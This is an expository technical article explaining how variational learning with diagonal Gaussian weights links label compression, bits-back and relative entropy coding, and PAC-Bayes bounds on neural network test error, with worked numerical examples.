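# Compression and generalization bounds for neural networks from variational learning with diagonal Gaussian weights

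## What it means to compress labels with a neural network

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of $K$ possible labels. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes until the network gives high probability to the correct labels of $n$ training examples. The number of weights, $d$, is often ten or more times $n$, and networks of that size can reach near-zero training error even when the labels are random. When trained on real labels, the same networks usually predict well on new images too. This contrast prompted Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, to look for a property of trained networks other than size that would explain it.

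The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, ranks models by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data given the model. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, and trained the means and variances to shorten the total description. This method is now called variational learning. The description length of the weights is measured by a KL divergence. The KL divergence also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about error on new data.

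### Alice, Bob and the log loss

Alice has the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Bob has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and Bob must recover every label exactly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, set the problem up this way, and "code length" here always means the number of bits that Alice needs. The inputs are free. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out, this is the usual convention in supervised learning, where the aim is to predict labels from inputs and nobody is trying to model the pixels. (Hinton and van Camp had real-valued outputs instead of classes, so their sender transmits the gap between the network's output and the correct value.)

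Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a model $p(y\mid x)$, fixed before Alice looked at any labels, which they can turn into a code. If no codeword is the beginning of another, Bob can always tell where a message ends, and the code satisfies the Kraft inequality, which says that the sum of $2^{-L}$ over all possible messages is at most 1, where $L$ is the length of a message's codeword. A one-bit codeword therefore uses half of this total, and a two-bit codeword uses a quarter. Probabilities also divide up a total of 1, and any distribution $P$ yields such a code, in which each message takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, rounded up. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) presents this result in a box captioned "The most important observation of this tutorial."

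Alice treats the whole sequence of $n$ labels as one message, so the rounding costs her at most one bit in total. Ignoring that bit, the code length is

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This is the log loss, or cross-entropy, that most classifiers minimize during training, summed over the examples and taken to base 2. A correct label takes about 0.014 bits if the model gave it probability 0.99, one bit at 0.5, and about ten bits at 0.001, so confident mistakes add many bits to the message. If the labels come from $p$, no other code has a shorter expected length, but Bob can decode the message even if they don't.

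### The code that learns nothing

The simplest shared model gives every class probability $1/K$. The resulting uniform code spends $\log_2 K$ bits on each label, requires no training, and serves as the benchmark. Two image collections supply most of the published figures. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, distribute, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. With ten classes a label costs 3.32 bits, so the uniform code comes to

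- $60{,}000 \times \log_2 10 = 199$ kbits (thousands of bits) for MNIST
- $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 = 166$ kbits for CIFAR-10.

Any given code can compress only a small fraction of label sequences much below $n\log_2 K$ bits, because there are $K^n$ possible sequences and fewer than $2^m$ binary strings shorter than $m$ bits. Blier and Ollivier use this count to derive a limit for labels drawn uniformly at random: with probability at least $1-2^{-\delta}$, any given coding procedure needs at least $n\log_2 K-\delta-1$ bits. With $\delta=20$, the chance of saving more than 21 bits on random labels is below one in a million, for any network and any training method. A code that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance and that saves even one of MNIST's 199 kbits therefore captures a real relation between images and labels.

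### Paying for the model

A trained network predicts labels far better than the uniform model does, but Bob cannot reproduce it because Alice trained it on the labels, which he does not have.

Alice can't avoid these extra bits by using whichever model turns out to fit best, as Grünwald shows with a small example. The candidate models for a sequence of coin tosses are nine coins, which land heads with probability 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If every sequence had a codeword as short as its best-fitting coin allows, the sum of $2^{-L}$ over all sequences would exceed 1, which violates the Kraft inequality. Intuitively, Bob would not know which coin to decode with. Alice has to tell him, and naming one coin out of nine takes $\log_2 9\approx 3.2$ bits.

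With a network in place of the coins, Alice sends the weights first and then the labels, coded with the network that those weights define. This is a two-part code. Writing $\theta$ for a particular setting of the $d$ weights, its length is

$$L_{\text{weights}}(\theta)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

A network that has memorized its training set makes the second term almost zero, and then the whole bill sits in the first.

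Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, so sending a million weights in that form takes 32 Mbits. In Blier and Ollivier's comparison, this is nearly 200 times as long as the uniform code for CIFAR-10. From earlier work on shrinking networks, they report an MNIST digit classifier with 98.4% test accuracy whose weights take 8.6 Mbits, and a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% accuracy whose weights take 428 Mbits, more than 2,500 times the uniform code. Engineers can prune some weights and round the rest, usually to fit a model onto a phone. This reduces the weights to about 400 kbits for MNIST and 14 Mbits for CIFAR-10, which are 2 and 83 times the respective uniform codes, and Alice must still send the labels.

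The number of weights is only part of the problem, though. One experiment that Blier and Ollivier draw on confined training to a random low-dimensional slice of weight space, which Bob can regenerate from a shared random seed. A small network then needed only 290 free numbers to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. At 32 bits each, they take up 9,280 bits, about a twentieth of the uniform code. The accuracy is poor by MNIST standards, and the figure leaves out the bits needed to encode the labels. Still, the result suggests that most of those 32 million bits have nothing to do with the task.

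### Sending the weights imprecisely

If the last twenty binary digits of a weight make no difference to the predictions, Alice should not send them. In theory, for classical statistical models with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, each parameter should be rounded to a grid with spacing of order $1/\sqrt n$, which according to Grünwald takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per parameter. With the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10, that is 7.8 bits. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this rule. Even if they didn't, a million weights at 7.8 bits each would take 47 times as many bits as the uniform code.

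The rule applies one tolerance to every weight, but some weights must be nearly exact, while others can move a long way without visibly changing the output. Hinton and van Camp called a single tolerance "a terrible waste of bits." Dziugaite and Roy connect the same idea with the older idea of flat minima, which are wide regions of weight space where the training loss stays low. A solution in such a region takes fewer digits to state than one in a narrow valley. The two-part codes in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) follow the same intuition. They give shorter codewords to hypotheses that fill more of the parameter space, up to a set error tolerance, because stating them takes less precision.

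A network can have a million weights, too many for anyone to choose the precision of each by hand. Gradient descent can't easily choose it either, because the code length of a rounded weight changes in jumps and has no smooth derivative. Hinton and van Camp therefore added noise to the weights instead of rounding them. Alice describes each weight by a distribution, wide where precision is unimportant and narrow where it matters, and training can adjust the width continuously. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) states that this shortens the code only if the noise doesn't damage the fit too much. In principle, noise can compress as well as rounding, since *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that every two-part code has an equivalent noisy code. That proof allows distributions of any form, however, and restricting them to independent Gaussians,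 as Hinton and van Camp did, may well make the code longer.

### The price of one weight

The scheme needs two distributions over the weights, a prior and a posterior. Alice and Bob agree on the prior before Alice sees the labels. It is a Gaussian $N(w_0,\lambda I)$, centred on some starting point $w_0$, with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight. Alice then learns the posterior from the labels. It is a diagonal Gaussian $N(w,\mathrm{diag}(s))$, also called mean-field, in which the weights are uncorrelated and each has its own mean and variance, given by the entries of $w$ and $s$.

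The KL divergence from prior to posterior is the expected log ratio of their densities,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

where $q$ is the posterior, $p$ the prior, and the average runs over weights drawn from $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, with base-2 logarithms in bits, and one nat is $\log_2 e\approx 1.44$ bits. The literature uses both: Blier and Ollivier count in bits, while Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), counts in nats.

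This divergence is the net code length for the weights, because Bob can recover the random bits Alice used to pick her weight sample (the bits-back argument). The total length of the variational code is the KL divergence plus the average log loss of the labels under weights drawn from the posterior.

Since the weights are independent under both distributions, the KL divergence is a sum of $d$ separate charges. For a single weight, with $w$, $w_0$ and $s$ now standing for that weight's own values, Hinton and van Camp's formula becomes

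$$\frac12\left[\frac{s}{\lambda}-1+\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{\lambda}{s}\right]\ \text{nats}.$$

The squared term penalizes moving the mean away from the prior mean. The logarithm penalizes precision and grows as the posterior narrows. The remaining term, $s/\lambda-1$, penalizes a posterior wider than the prior.

Take a prior with standard deviation 0.05 around zero, the width that Blier and Ollivier used in their own experiments, and suppose that training leaves one weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.025. Then $\lambda=0.0025$ and $s=0.000625$, which gives

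$$\tfrac12\,[\,0.25-1+4+1.386\,]\approx 2.32\ \text{nats}\approx 3.3\ \text{bits}.$$

Moving the mean by two prior standard deviations accounts for 2 of the 2.32 nats, and halving the spread accounts for the other 0.32. Halving the spread again, to 0.0125, raises the total to 4.2 bits, and each further halving adds nearly one more bit, as an extra binary digit would. An exactly specified weight would need infinitely many bits. A weight whose posterior equals the prior needs none, because Bob can draw it from the prior himself, and it carries no information about the labels.

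Three bits is much less than thirty-two, but it is still about what the uniform code uses for one CIFAR-10 label. A million weights like the one above would take 3.3 Mbits, twenty times the benchmark. To match the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a million-weight network must average less than 0.17 bits per weight, because 0.17 would leave no bits for the labels. With 0.17 bits, the standard deviation of a weight whose mean stays at zero can narrow only from 0.05 to about 0.034. So a large network can compress its labels only if nearly all of its weights stay close to the prior.

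Alice's code length doesn't include the bits needed to describe the network architecture or the prior. Graves accepts this omission as long as both descriptions are tiny compared with the labels. If the architecture or the prior carried much information about the labels, a short code would no longer be evidence that the network had learned anything general.

A bound on code length guarantees that the $n$ training labels fit into a certain number of bits, including the bits for the weights, wherever the labels came from. If new examples come from the same source as the training set, a bound on test error guarantees that, with high probability, a network with weights drawn from the posterior will misclassify at most a stated fraction of them.

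## Why the KL divergence is a code length

In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, Alice does not send the mean and variance of each noisy weight, which would seem to take more bits than sending a plain number. She draws one exact network from her posterior and sends that. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can work out the mean and variance of every weight, and from them the random bits that Alice used for the draw. If Alice wanted to send him those bits anyway, they can be subtracted from the code length of the weights, which leaves the KL divergence as the net code length.

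### The bits-back argument

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace (1990) and credit Hinton and van Camp with the name "bits-back". Wallace started from a code in which the same data have several valid codewords. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally probable under the prior and fit the labels equally well. Alice can send either one in the same number of bits, and Bob will decode the same labels. If she uses the next bit of another file to choose between them, Bob can recover that bit from her choice, provided he knows the two options. Her message then also carries one bit of the other file, so the labels account for one bit less than the message's full length.

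With a Gaussian posterior, Alice chooses among a huge number of settings with unequal probabilities. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (Flamich, 2024) explains how to turn random bits into such a choice by running a compression code backwards. In a good code for the posterior, a value with probability 1/8 has a three-bit codeword. A stream of fair coin tosses begins with that codeword one time in eight, so decoding the stream produces the value with the right probability and uses three bits. Encoding the value recovers those three bits.

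Hinton and van Camp's procedure then runs as follows.

1. Alice trains on the labels and obtains the posterior $q$.
2. She divides the range of each weight into intervals of some tiny width $t$, the tolerance. Her spare random bits pick one interval per weight, with the probabilities that $q$ gives them. The result is an exact network $\theta$.
3. She codes $\theta$ under the prior $p$ and sends it.
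4. She codes the labels with the predictions of $\theta$ and sends them too.
5. Bob decodes $\theta$ and then the labels. He now has everything that Alice trained on, so he runs the same learning algorithm and obtains the same $q$.
6. From $q$ and $\theta$ he recovers Alice's random bits.

For a single weight with value $\theta$, the chosen interval has prior probability of about $t\,p(\theta)$, so sending it takes

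$$C(\theta)=-\log_2 t-\log_2 p(\theta)\ \text{bits}.$$

The same interval has posterior probability of about $t\,q(\theta)$, so picking it used up, and later gives back,

$$R(\theta)=-\log_2 t-\log_2 q(\theta)\ \text{bits}.$$

The term $-\log_2 t$ grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks, but it appears in both expressions and cancels when Alice subtracts the refund. Averaging over the posterior leaves

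$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[C(\theta)-R(\theta)]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log_2\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

In the earlier example, the weight has posterior mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.025, and the prior has mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. With a tolerance of $2^{-10}$, Alice sends 10.07 bits on average and Bob recovers 6.73. With a tolerance of $2^{-20}$, the figures are 20.07 and 16.73. The difference is 3.34 bits in both cases, which matches the formula for one weight. This is an average, but the difference for a single draw can be negative. If the draw is 0.05, where the prior density is higher than the posterior density, Bob recovers 1.2 bits more than Alice sends.

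Adding up the weights and including the labels gives the length of the variational code,

$$L_{\text{var}}(q)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\right].$$

### How far it is from the Bayesian code

The derivation does not depend on Gaussians or neural networks, and Honkela and Valpola state it for any model and any distribution $q$ over its parameters. In the discrete case, if $q$ puts all its probability on one setting, the sender has no choice to make, so no bits are refunded and the formula reduces to the two-part code. They also find that the message is shortest when $q$ is the exact Bayesian posterior.

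The proof compares the variational code with one that has no learned weights in it. Alice and Bob both know the prior and the inputs, so in principle they can both average the predictions of every possible network, weighted by the prior:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, $p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})$ is a probability distribution over sequences of all $n$ labels, written $y_{1:n}$. Alice and Bob can agree on this distribution before Alice looks at any labels, so it yields an ordinary code of length $L_{\text{Bayes}}=-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})$. This length is hard to compute because the marginal likelihood is an integral over all $d$ weights.

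Bayes' rule says that the exact posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},y_{1:n})=\frac{p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})}.$$

Writing the variational code length as a single expectation and substituting for the product $p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta)$ gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{var}}(q)&=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log_2\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)\,p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)}\right]\\
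&=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log_2\frac{q(\theta)}{p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},y_{1:n})}\right]\\
&=L_{\text{Bayes}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last term is never negative, so the variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian one, and the two are equal in length only if $q$ is the exact posterior. Since $L_{\text{Bayes}}$ doesn't depend on $q$, training $q$ to shorten the code is the same as moving it closer to the exact posterior. Machine-learning papers usually flip the sign and call $-L_{\text{var}}$ the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

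Blier and Ollivier print the same identity with the arguments of the last divergence swapped, as $\mathrm{KL}(\text{exact posterior}\,\|\,q)$. This is a slip, and the two directions can differ greatly. Suppose the exact posterior of a weight has two equal Gaussian peaks, ten standard deviations apart, and $q$ matches one of them. The correct divergence is 1 bit, because $q$ has missed half of the probability. The swapped one is about 35 bits, because it averages over the exact posterior, half of which lies where $q$ is almost zero. (Honkela and Valpola note that the swapped direction is the right one for a different purpose, which is approximating the posterior so as to minimize expected log loss.)

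Peaks of this kind occur in neural networks because exchanging two units in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the prior is centred on zero, the exact posterior therefore has a matching copy of every peak for each ordering of the units. A layer of 200 units has $200!$ orderings, and a $q$ confined to one of them is at least $\log_2 200!\approx 1{,}245$ bits longer than the Bayesian code. Honkela and Valpola see this as a reason to compare models by $L_{\text{var}}$ rather than by the exact evidence, which can be higher for a model because it has many equivalent versions, even though only one will be used.

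The restriction to uncorrelated weights also lengthens the code. If the exact posterior of two weights is a Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, the closest diagonal Gaussian has a KL divergence of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats from it. With a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits for the pair and 0.6 bits per weight, against a limit of 0.17 bits per weight for a million-weight network on CIFAR-10. Nobody can calculate the whole gap for a real network, because that would require the exact posterior. A long variational code may therefore mean that the network and prior suit the data badly, or only that $q$ is a poor approximation.

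### What Alice and Bob would need

Recovering the random bits saves Alice something only if they encode other data she has to send, and she needs a great deal of it. A million weights like the one in the example, at a tolerance of $2^{-10}$, use 6.7 Mbits of random bits, about 40 times the length of the uniform code for CIFAR-10. If the posterior of every weight equals the prior, they use even more: the net code length is zero, but Alice still sends 7.7 Mbits, all of which Bob recovers. The other data must also look like fair coin tosses, as a well-compressed file does, or the draw will not follow $q$. Without such a file, Alice saves nothing and the weights take up their full exact code length.

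Bob must also repeat the training exactly. Training usually involves random starting weights and other random choices, so running the same program twice gives two different posteriors. Hinton and van Camp remark in a footnote that Alice can send random starting weights by the bits-back method too, which adds nothing to the net message length. It is simpler for Alice and Bob to agree on a random seed beforehand, as Blier and Ollivier suggest for another code that relies on repeatable training. If Bob's posterior still differed slightly, he could recover the wrong random bits, but he would still have the labels because he decodes them before he starts training.

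Even when both conditions hold, the usual output of the calculation is a number and not a compressed file. Blier and Ollivier say outright that they care only about the theoretical length. For someone who wants to know whether a network has found a real pattern in the labels, that is enough, and the inequality between the two codes shows why. The Bayesian code is an ordinary code that satisfies the Kraft inequality. It involves no refund, no spare file and no training, and for every sequence of labels it is at most as long as the variational code. So if someone computes a variational length of 100 kbits, a valid code of 100 kbits or less exists, although nobody has the computing power to use it. The only condition is that the prior was fixed without looking at the labels. (Hinton and van Camp's own prior did not meet it, since they fitted its mean and variance during training.)

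The theoretical code length doesn't help someone who wants to store a network. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) point out in *Minimal Random Code Learning* that Bob can recover the random bits used to choose the weights only because he receives the labels as well as the weights. A phone that downloads a trained classifier has no training data, so it can't rerun the training to recover those bits. Earlier methods motivated by the bits-back argument, such as Bayesian Compression (2017), produced one fixed set of weights, then pruned, rounded and coded them conventionally.

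In at least one case, the weights alone are enough for the receiver to recover the bits that the sender used to make a random choice. Flamich describes a method, developed with He and others, for language models that compute the same function after their weight matrices are rotated. The sender uses spare bits to pick a random rotation and stores the rotated weights. The receiver factorizes the rotated matrix to recover the rotation, except for some plus and minus signs, which the sender supplies using one bit each. This cut storage by up to 5–7%. The method works because the receiver can identify the random choice from the weights, which is not possible for a random draw from a Gaussian posterior.

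### Sending a posterior sample without a refund

Flamich uses the name "relative entropy coding" for a family of methods that send one random draw from $q$ using close to the KL divergence in bits, without relying on recovering any bits afterward. Information theorists call the problem channel simulation. Alice and Bob share the seed of a random number generator, so both can produce the same list of networks drawn from the prior. Alice searches the list for a network that can serve as a draw from her posterior $q$, and sends Bob its position.

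Flamich credits Havasi and colleagues with bringing the technique into machine learning. Their version, minimal random code learning, takes these steps:

1. Alice generates $K=e^{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$ networks from the prior, with the divergence in nats.
2. She gives each network a score of $q(\theta)/p(\theta)$.
3. She picks one at random, with probability proportional to its score.
4. She sends its index, which takes $\ln K=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ nats.

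Bob uses the seed to regenerate the network with that index. He doesn't need the labels or the learning algorithm, and he never learns what $q$ was. If Alice also wants to send the labels, she codes them with the chosen network, and the total length is roughly the variational code length.

The length of the list follows from the definition of the divergence. For a typical draw from $q$, the ratio $q(\theta)/p(\theta)$ is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the region where $q$ puts most of its probability has a prior probability of about $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. Alice therefore needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ prior draws to find one in that region. For the weight in the running example, the divergence is 2.32 nats and the list has ten entries.

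With a list of this length the chosen network follows $q$ only approximately. Havasi and colleagues prove that the error becomes small once Alice makes the list somewhat longer, which adds a few nats to the index, as long as the log ratio of $q$ to $p$ rarely rises far above its average. For exact draws they rely on a theorem by Harsha and colleagues from 2010. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the data and the weights, which equals the KL divergence averaged over possible data sets if the prior is the average of the resulting posteriors. No method can have an expected message length below $I$, and the best one needs at most

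$$I+2\log(I+1)+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. When $I$ is 10,000 nats, the logarithmic term is 18 nats. For some distributions a logarithmic excess is unavoidable, according to results that Flamich cites. Flamich also computes a lower bound for identical independent Gaussians, and there the excess grows roughly as half the base-2 logarithm of their number, or about ten bits for a million weights. For a large network this is negligible, so the KL divergence is very nearly the true price of sending a posterior sample, with or without bits back.

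Flamich warns against treating the two methods as one, even though the same divergence appears in both. In the bits-back argument, the divergence is the length of a much longer message minus the bits the receiver recovers. In relative entropy coding, it is close to the length of the message Alice actually sends.

Doing without the refund takes more computing time, because the list of prior draws grows exponentially with the divergence. Six weights like the one above need about 1.1 million draws, and ten need 12 billion. Exact sampling is slower still. Flamich proves that any method that selects an exact posterior draw from a list of prior draws must examine, on average, at least as many draws as the largest value of $q(\theta)/p(\theta)$. This value is 29 for the example weight and about $4\times10^{14}$ for ten such weights. If the posterior of even one weight is wider than its prior, the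 ratio is unbounded and the expected number of draws is infinite.

Havasi and colleagues divide the weights into blocks and code each block separately, which they can do because the weights are independent under a diagonal posterior. The search is then exponential only in the divergence of a single block, rather than of all the weights together. They also multiply the KL term in the training objective by an adjustable factor to choose the size of the compressed network in advance. On one standard MNIST classifier and one for CIFAR-10, their method gave the best test performance at any given size among the compression methods of 2018.

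Smaller blocks make the search faster but raise the overhead, because each block adds the constant term again. Flamich's thesis contains much faster algorithms for one-dimensional distributions, which Alice could use to send a diagonal Gaussian one weight at a time. But one extra bit per weight would add 1 Mbit for a million weights, six times the length of the uniform code for CIFAR-10. Coding many Gaussian weights together would avoid this, but in December 2024 Flamich still listed a fast algorithm for this as an open problem.

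## Why the same KL divergence bounds test error

The variational code measures how well a network compresses labels that Alice already has. To conclude anything about new images, she needs an assumption that connects them to the old ones, usually that all examples are independent draws from the same distribution. If someone chose a network before seeing the data, each training example then tests it just as a new example would. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its test error exceeds its error on $n$ training examples by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.

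This doesn't work for a trained network, because training selects it for its low training error, and among enough candidates some will score well by luck. Suppose for now that there are finitely many candidates. Alice can divide a total failure probability $\delta$ among them in proportion to a prior $p$, so that network $\theta$ gets the share $\delta\,p(\theta)$. Adding up the failure probabilities (the union bound) shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

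$$e(\theta)\le\hat e(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{p(\theta)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}},$$

where $\hat e(\theta)$ is its training error and $e(\theta)$ its test error. The term $\ln\frac{1}{p(\theta)}$ is the length in nats of the codeword for $\theta$, so the first part of the two-part code already appears in a bound on test error.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) applies this kind of bound to a network with 1,000,100 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Under a uniform prior, each weight takes one bit to encode. With 10,000 training images, no training errors and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a test error of at most 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip.) This bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Real-valued weights make the bound even worse, since their exact values need infinitely long codewords. As with the code,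 the remedy is to replace the single network with a distribution over networks.

### The theorem and its proof

PAC-Bayes bounds are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees for distributions over predictors. David McAllester proved the first ones in the late 1990s. The version below comes from Langford and Seeger (2001), and Dziugaite and Roy use it for neural networks.

Let $\hat e(q)$ be the fraction of the $n$ training examples that a network gets wrong, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. Let $e(q)$ be the probability that a network drawn from $q$ misclassifies a new example. The theorem compares these two error rates through the KL divergence between two biased coins, written in lower case:

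$$\mathrm{kl}(u\,\|\,v)=u\ln\frac uv+(1-u)\ln\frac{1-u}{1-v}.$$

Fix a prior $p$ and a failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(q)\,\|\,e(q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\frac n\delta}{n-1}.$$

The theorem is useful because it holds for every $q$ at once. Alice can look at the data, train $q$ however she likes and discard a hundred failed attempts, and the guarantee still covers the $q$ she ends up with, even if it isn't the Bayesian posterior.

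The proof starts with a single network $\theta$, chosen in advance. Its number of training errors, $k$, has a binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of $k$ errors by $\exp\big(n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\,\|\,e(\theta))\big)$ makes $e(\theta)$ cancel and leaves

$$\binom nk\left(\frac kn\right)^k\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{n-k}.$$

This is the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin with bias $k/n$, so it is at most 1. Since $k$ has $n+1$ possible values, the expectation over training sets satisfies

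$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat e(\theta)\|e(\theta))}\right]\le n+1.$$

The same limit holds for the average over networks drawn from the prior, provided the prior does not depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the prior average of $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}}$ is at most $(n+1)/\delta$.

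Alice cares about networks drawn from $q$, however, and the next step is a change of measure. For any function $f$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}[f(\theta)]\le\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p}\left[e^{f(\theta)}\right].$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because $\mathbb E_q[f]-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathbb E_q[\ln(e^f p/q)]$, which is at most $\ln\mathbb E_q[e^f p/q]\le\ln\mathbb E_p[e^f]$. The KL divergence enters the theorem here, as the price of moving from an average over the prior to an average over the posterior. Setting $f(\theta)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat e(\theta)\|e(\theta))$, and using the convexity of $\mathrm{kl}$ to move the average inside it, gives

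$$n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(q)\,\|\,e(q)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\frac{n+1}\delta,$$

which is slightly stronger than the theorem. A more careful count by Maurer replaces $n+1$ with $2\sqrt n$.

### Three ways to get a number out of it

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has $n=10{,}000$ training examples, a training error of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 500 nats, with $\delta=0.05$. The right-hand side of the theorem is then $(500+12.2)/9{,}999=0.0512$. The bound on test error is the largest $v$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.05\,\|\,v)\le0.0512$.

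This inversion has no simple formula, but Newton's method finds the answer quickly. Dziugaite and Roy take five steps, starting from a cruder bound. In the example, the sequence begins 0.210, 0.156, 0.151 and then stops changing. Since $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex in $v$, the steps approach the answer from above, so stopping early still gives a valid bound.

The cruder starting point comes from the inequality $2(u-v)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(u\,\|\,v)$, which turns the theorem into the square-root form

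$$e(q)\le\hat e(q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\frac n\delta}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The square-root bound gives 0.21 here, while exact inversion gives 0.15. With no training errors and the same KL divergence, they would give 0.16 and 0.05. At zero training error and fixed KL divergence, the inverted bound shrinks roughly as $1/n$, while the square-root bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. This difference matters for large networks, which often classify their whole training set correctly.

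Dziugaite and Roy nevertheless train with the square-root form. When the KL divergence is large, the inverted bound is nearly flat just below 1, so gradient descent has nothing to follow, while the square root still has a slope. The error count has no useful gradient either, so they replace it during training with the log loss in bits. The replacement is safe because a misclassified label had a predicted probability of at most one half and therefore costs at least one bit. After training, they return to error counts and invert $\mathrm{kl}$ numerically. (They can only estimate $\hat e(q)$ from a sample of networks, which requires a second, much smaller correction. With 100,000 draws and a further failure probability of 0.01, an observed error of 5% becomes 5.2%.)

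Olivier Catoni's bound has an adjustable number $\beta>0$, which Alice must choose before seeing the data:

$$e(q)\le\frac{1-\exp\left(-\beta\,\hat e(q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Since $1-e^{-x}\le x$, it implies the linear form

$$e(q)\le\frac{1}{1-e^{-\beta}}\left[\beta\,\hat e(q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right].$$

(Alquier's version of the linear form is missing a minus sign in the exponent.) With $\beta=1$, the example gives 0.151 for the exponential form and 0.159 for the linear one. Catoni's bound is attractive more for its objective than for its tightness. For a fixed $\beta$, minimizing either form over $q$ means minimizing $\beta n\,\hat e(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, a weighted sum of training errors and KL divergence.

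### The PAC-Bayes objective as a code length

That sum becomes the variational code length if log loss takes the place of the error count and $\beta$ has the right value. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, worked this out. Suppose that the log loss of a label, in nats, always lies between 0 and $B$. Dividing it by $B$ gives a loss between 0 and 1, to which Catoni's bound also applies. With $\beta=B$, the expected log loss on a new example is at most

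$$\frac{B}{1-e^{-B}}\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{L_{\text{var}}(q)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)\right],$$

with $L_{\text{var}}$ in nats. Nothing else in this expression depends on $q$, so the $q$ with the shortest variational code also has the smallest bound. In the linear form, the objective is simply $L_{\text{var}}(q)/n$ plus a constant. If $q$ can be any distribution, the exact Bayesian posterior therefore minimizes the bound as well as the code length.

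For diagonal Gaussian weights, *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) also identifies the right-hand side of such a bound with a variational code. Dziugaite and Roy note that when training error is near zero, their own bound is approximately $\hat e(q)$ plus the KL divergence divided by $n$, the same form as Hinton and van Camp's objective. Dziugaite and Roy also trained on that expression, with a differentiable loss in place of the error, and the results were no different.

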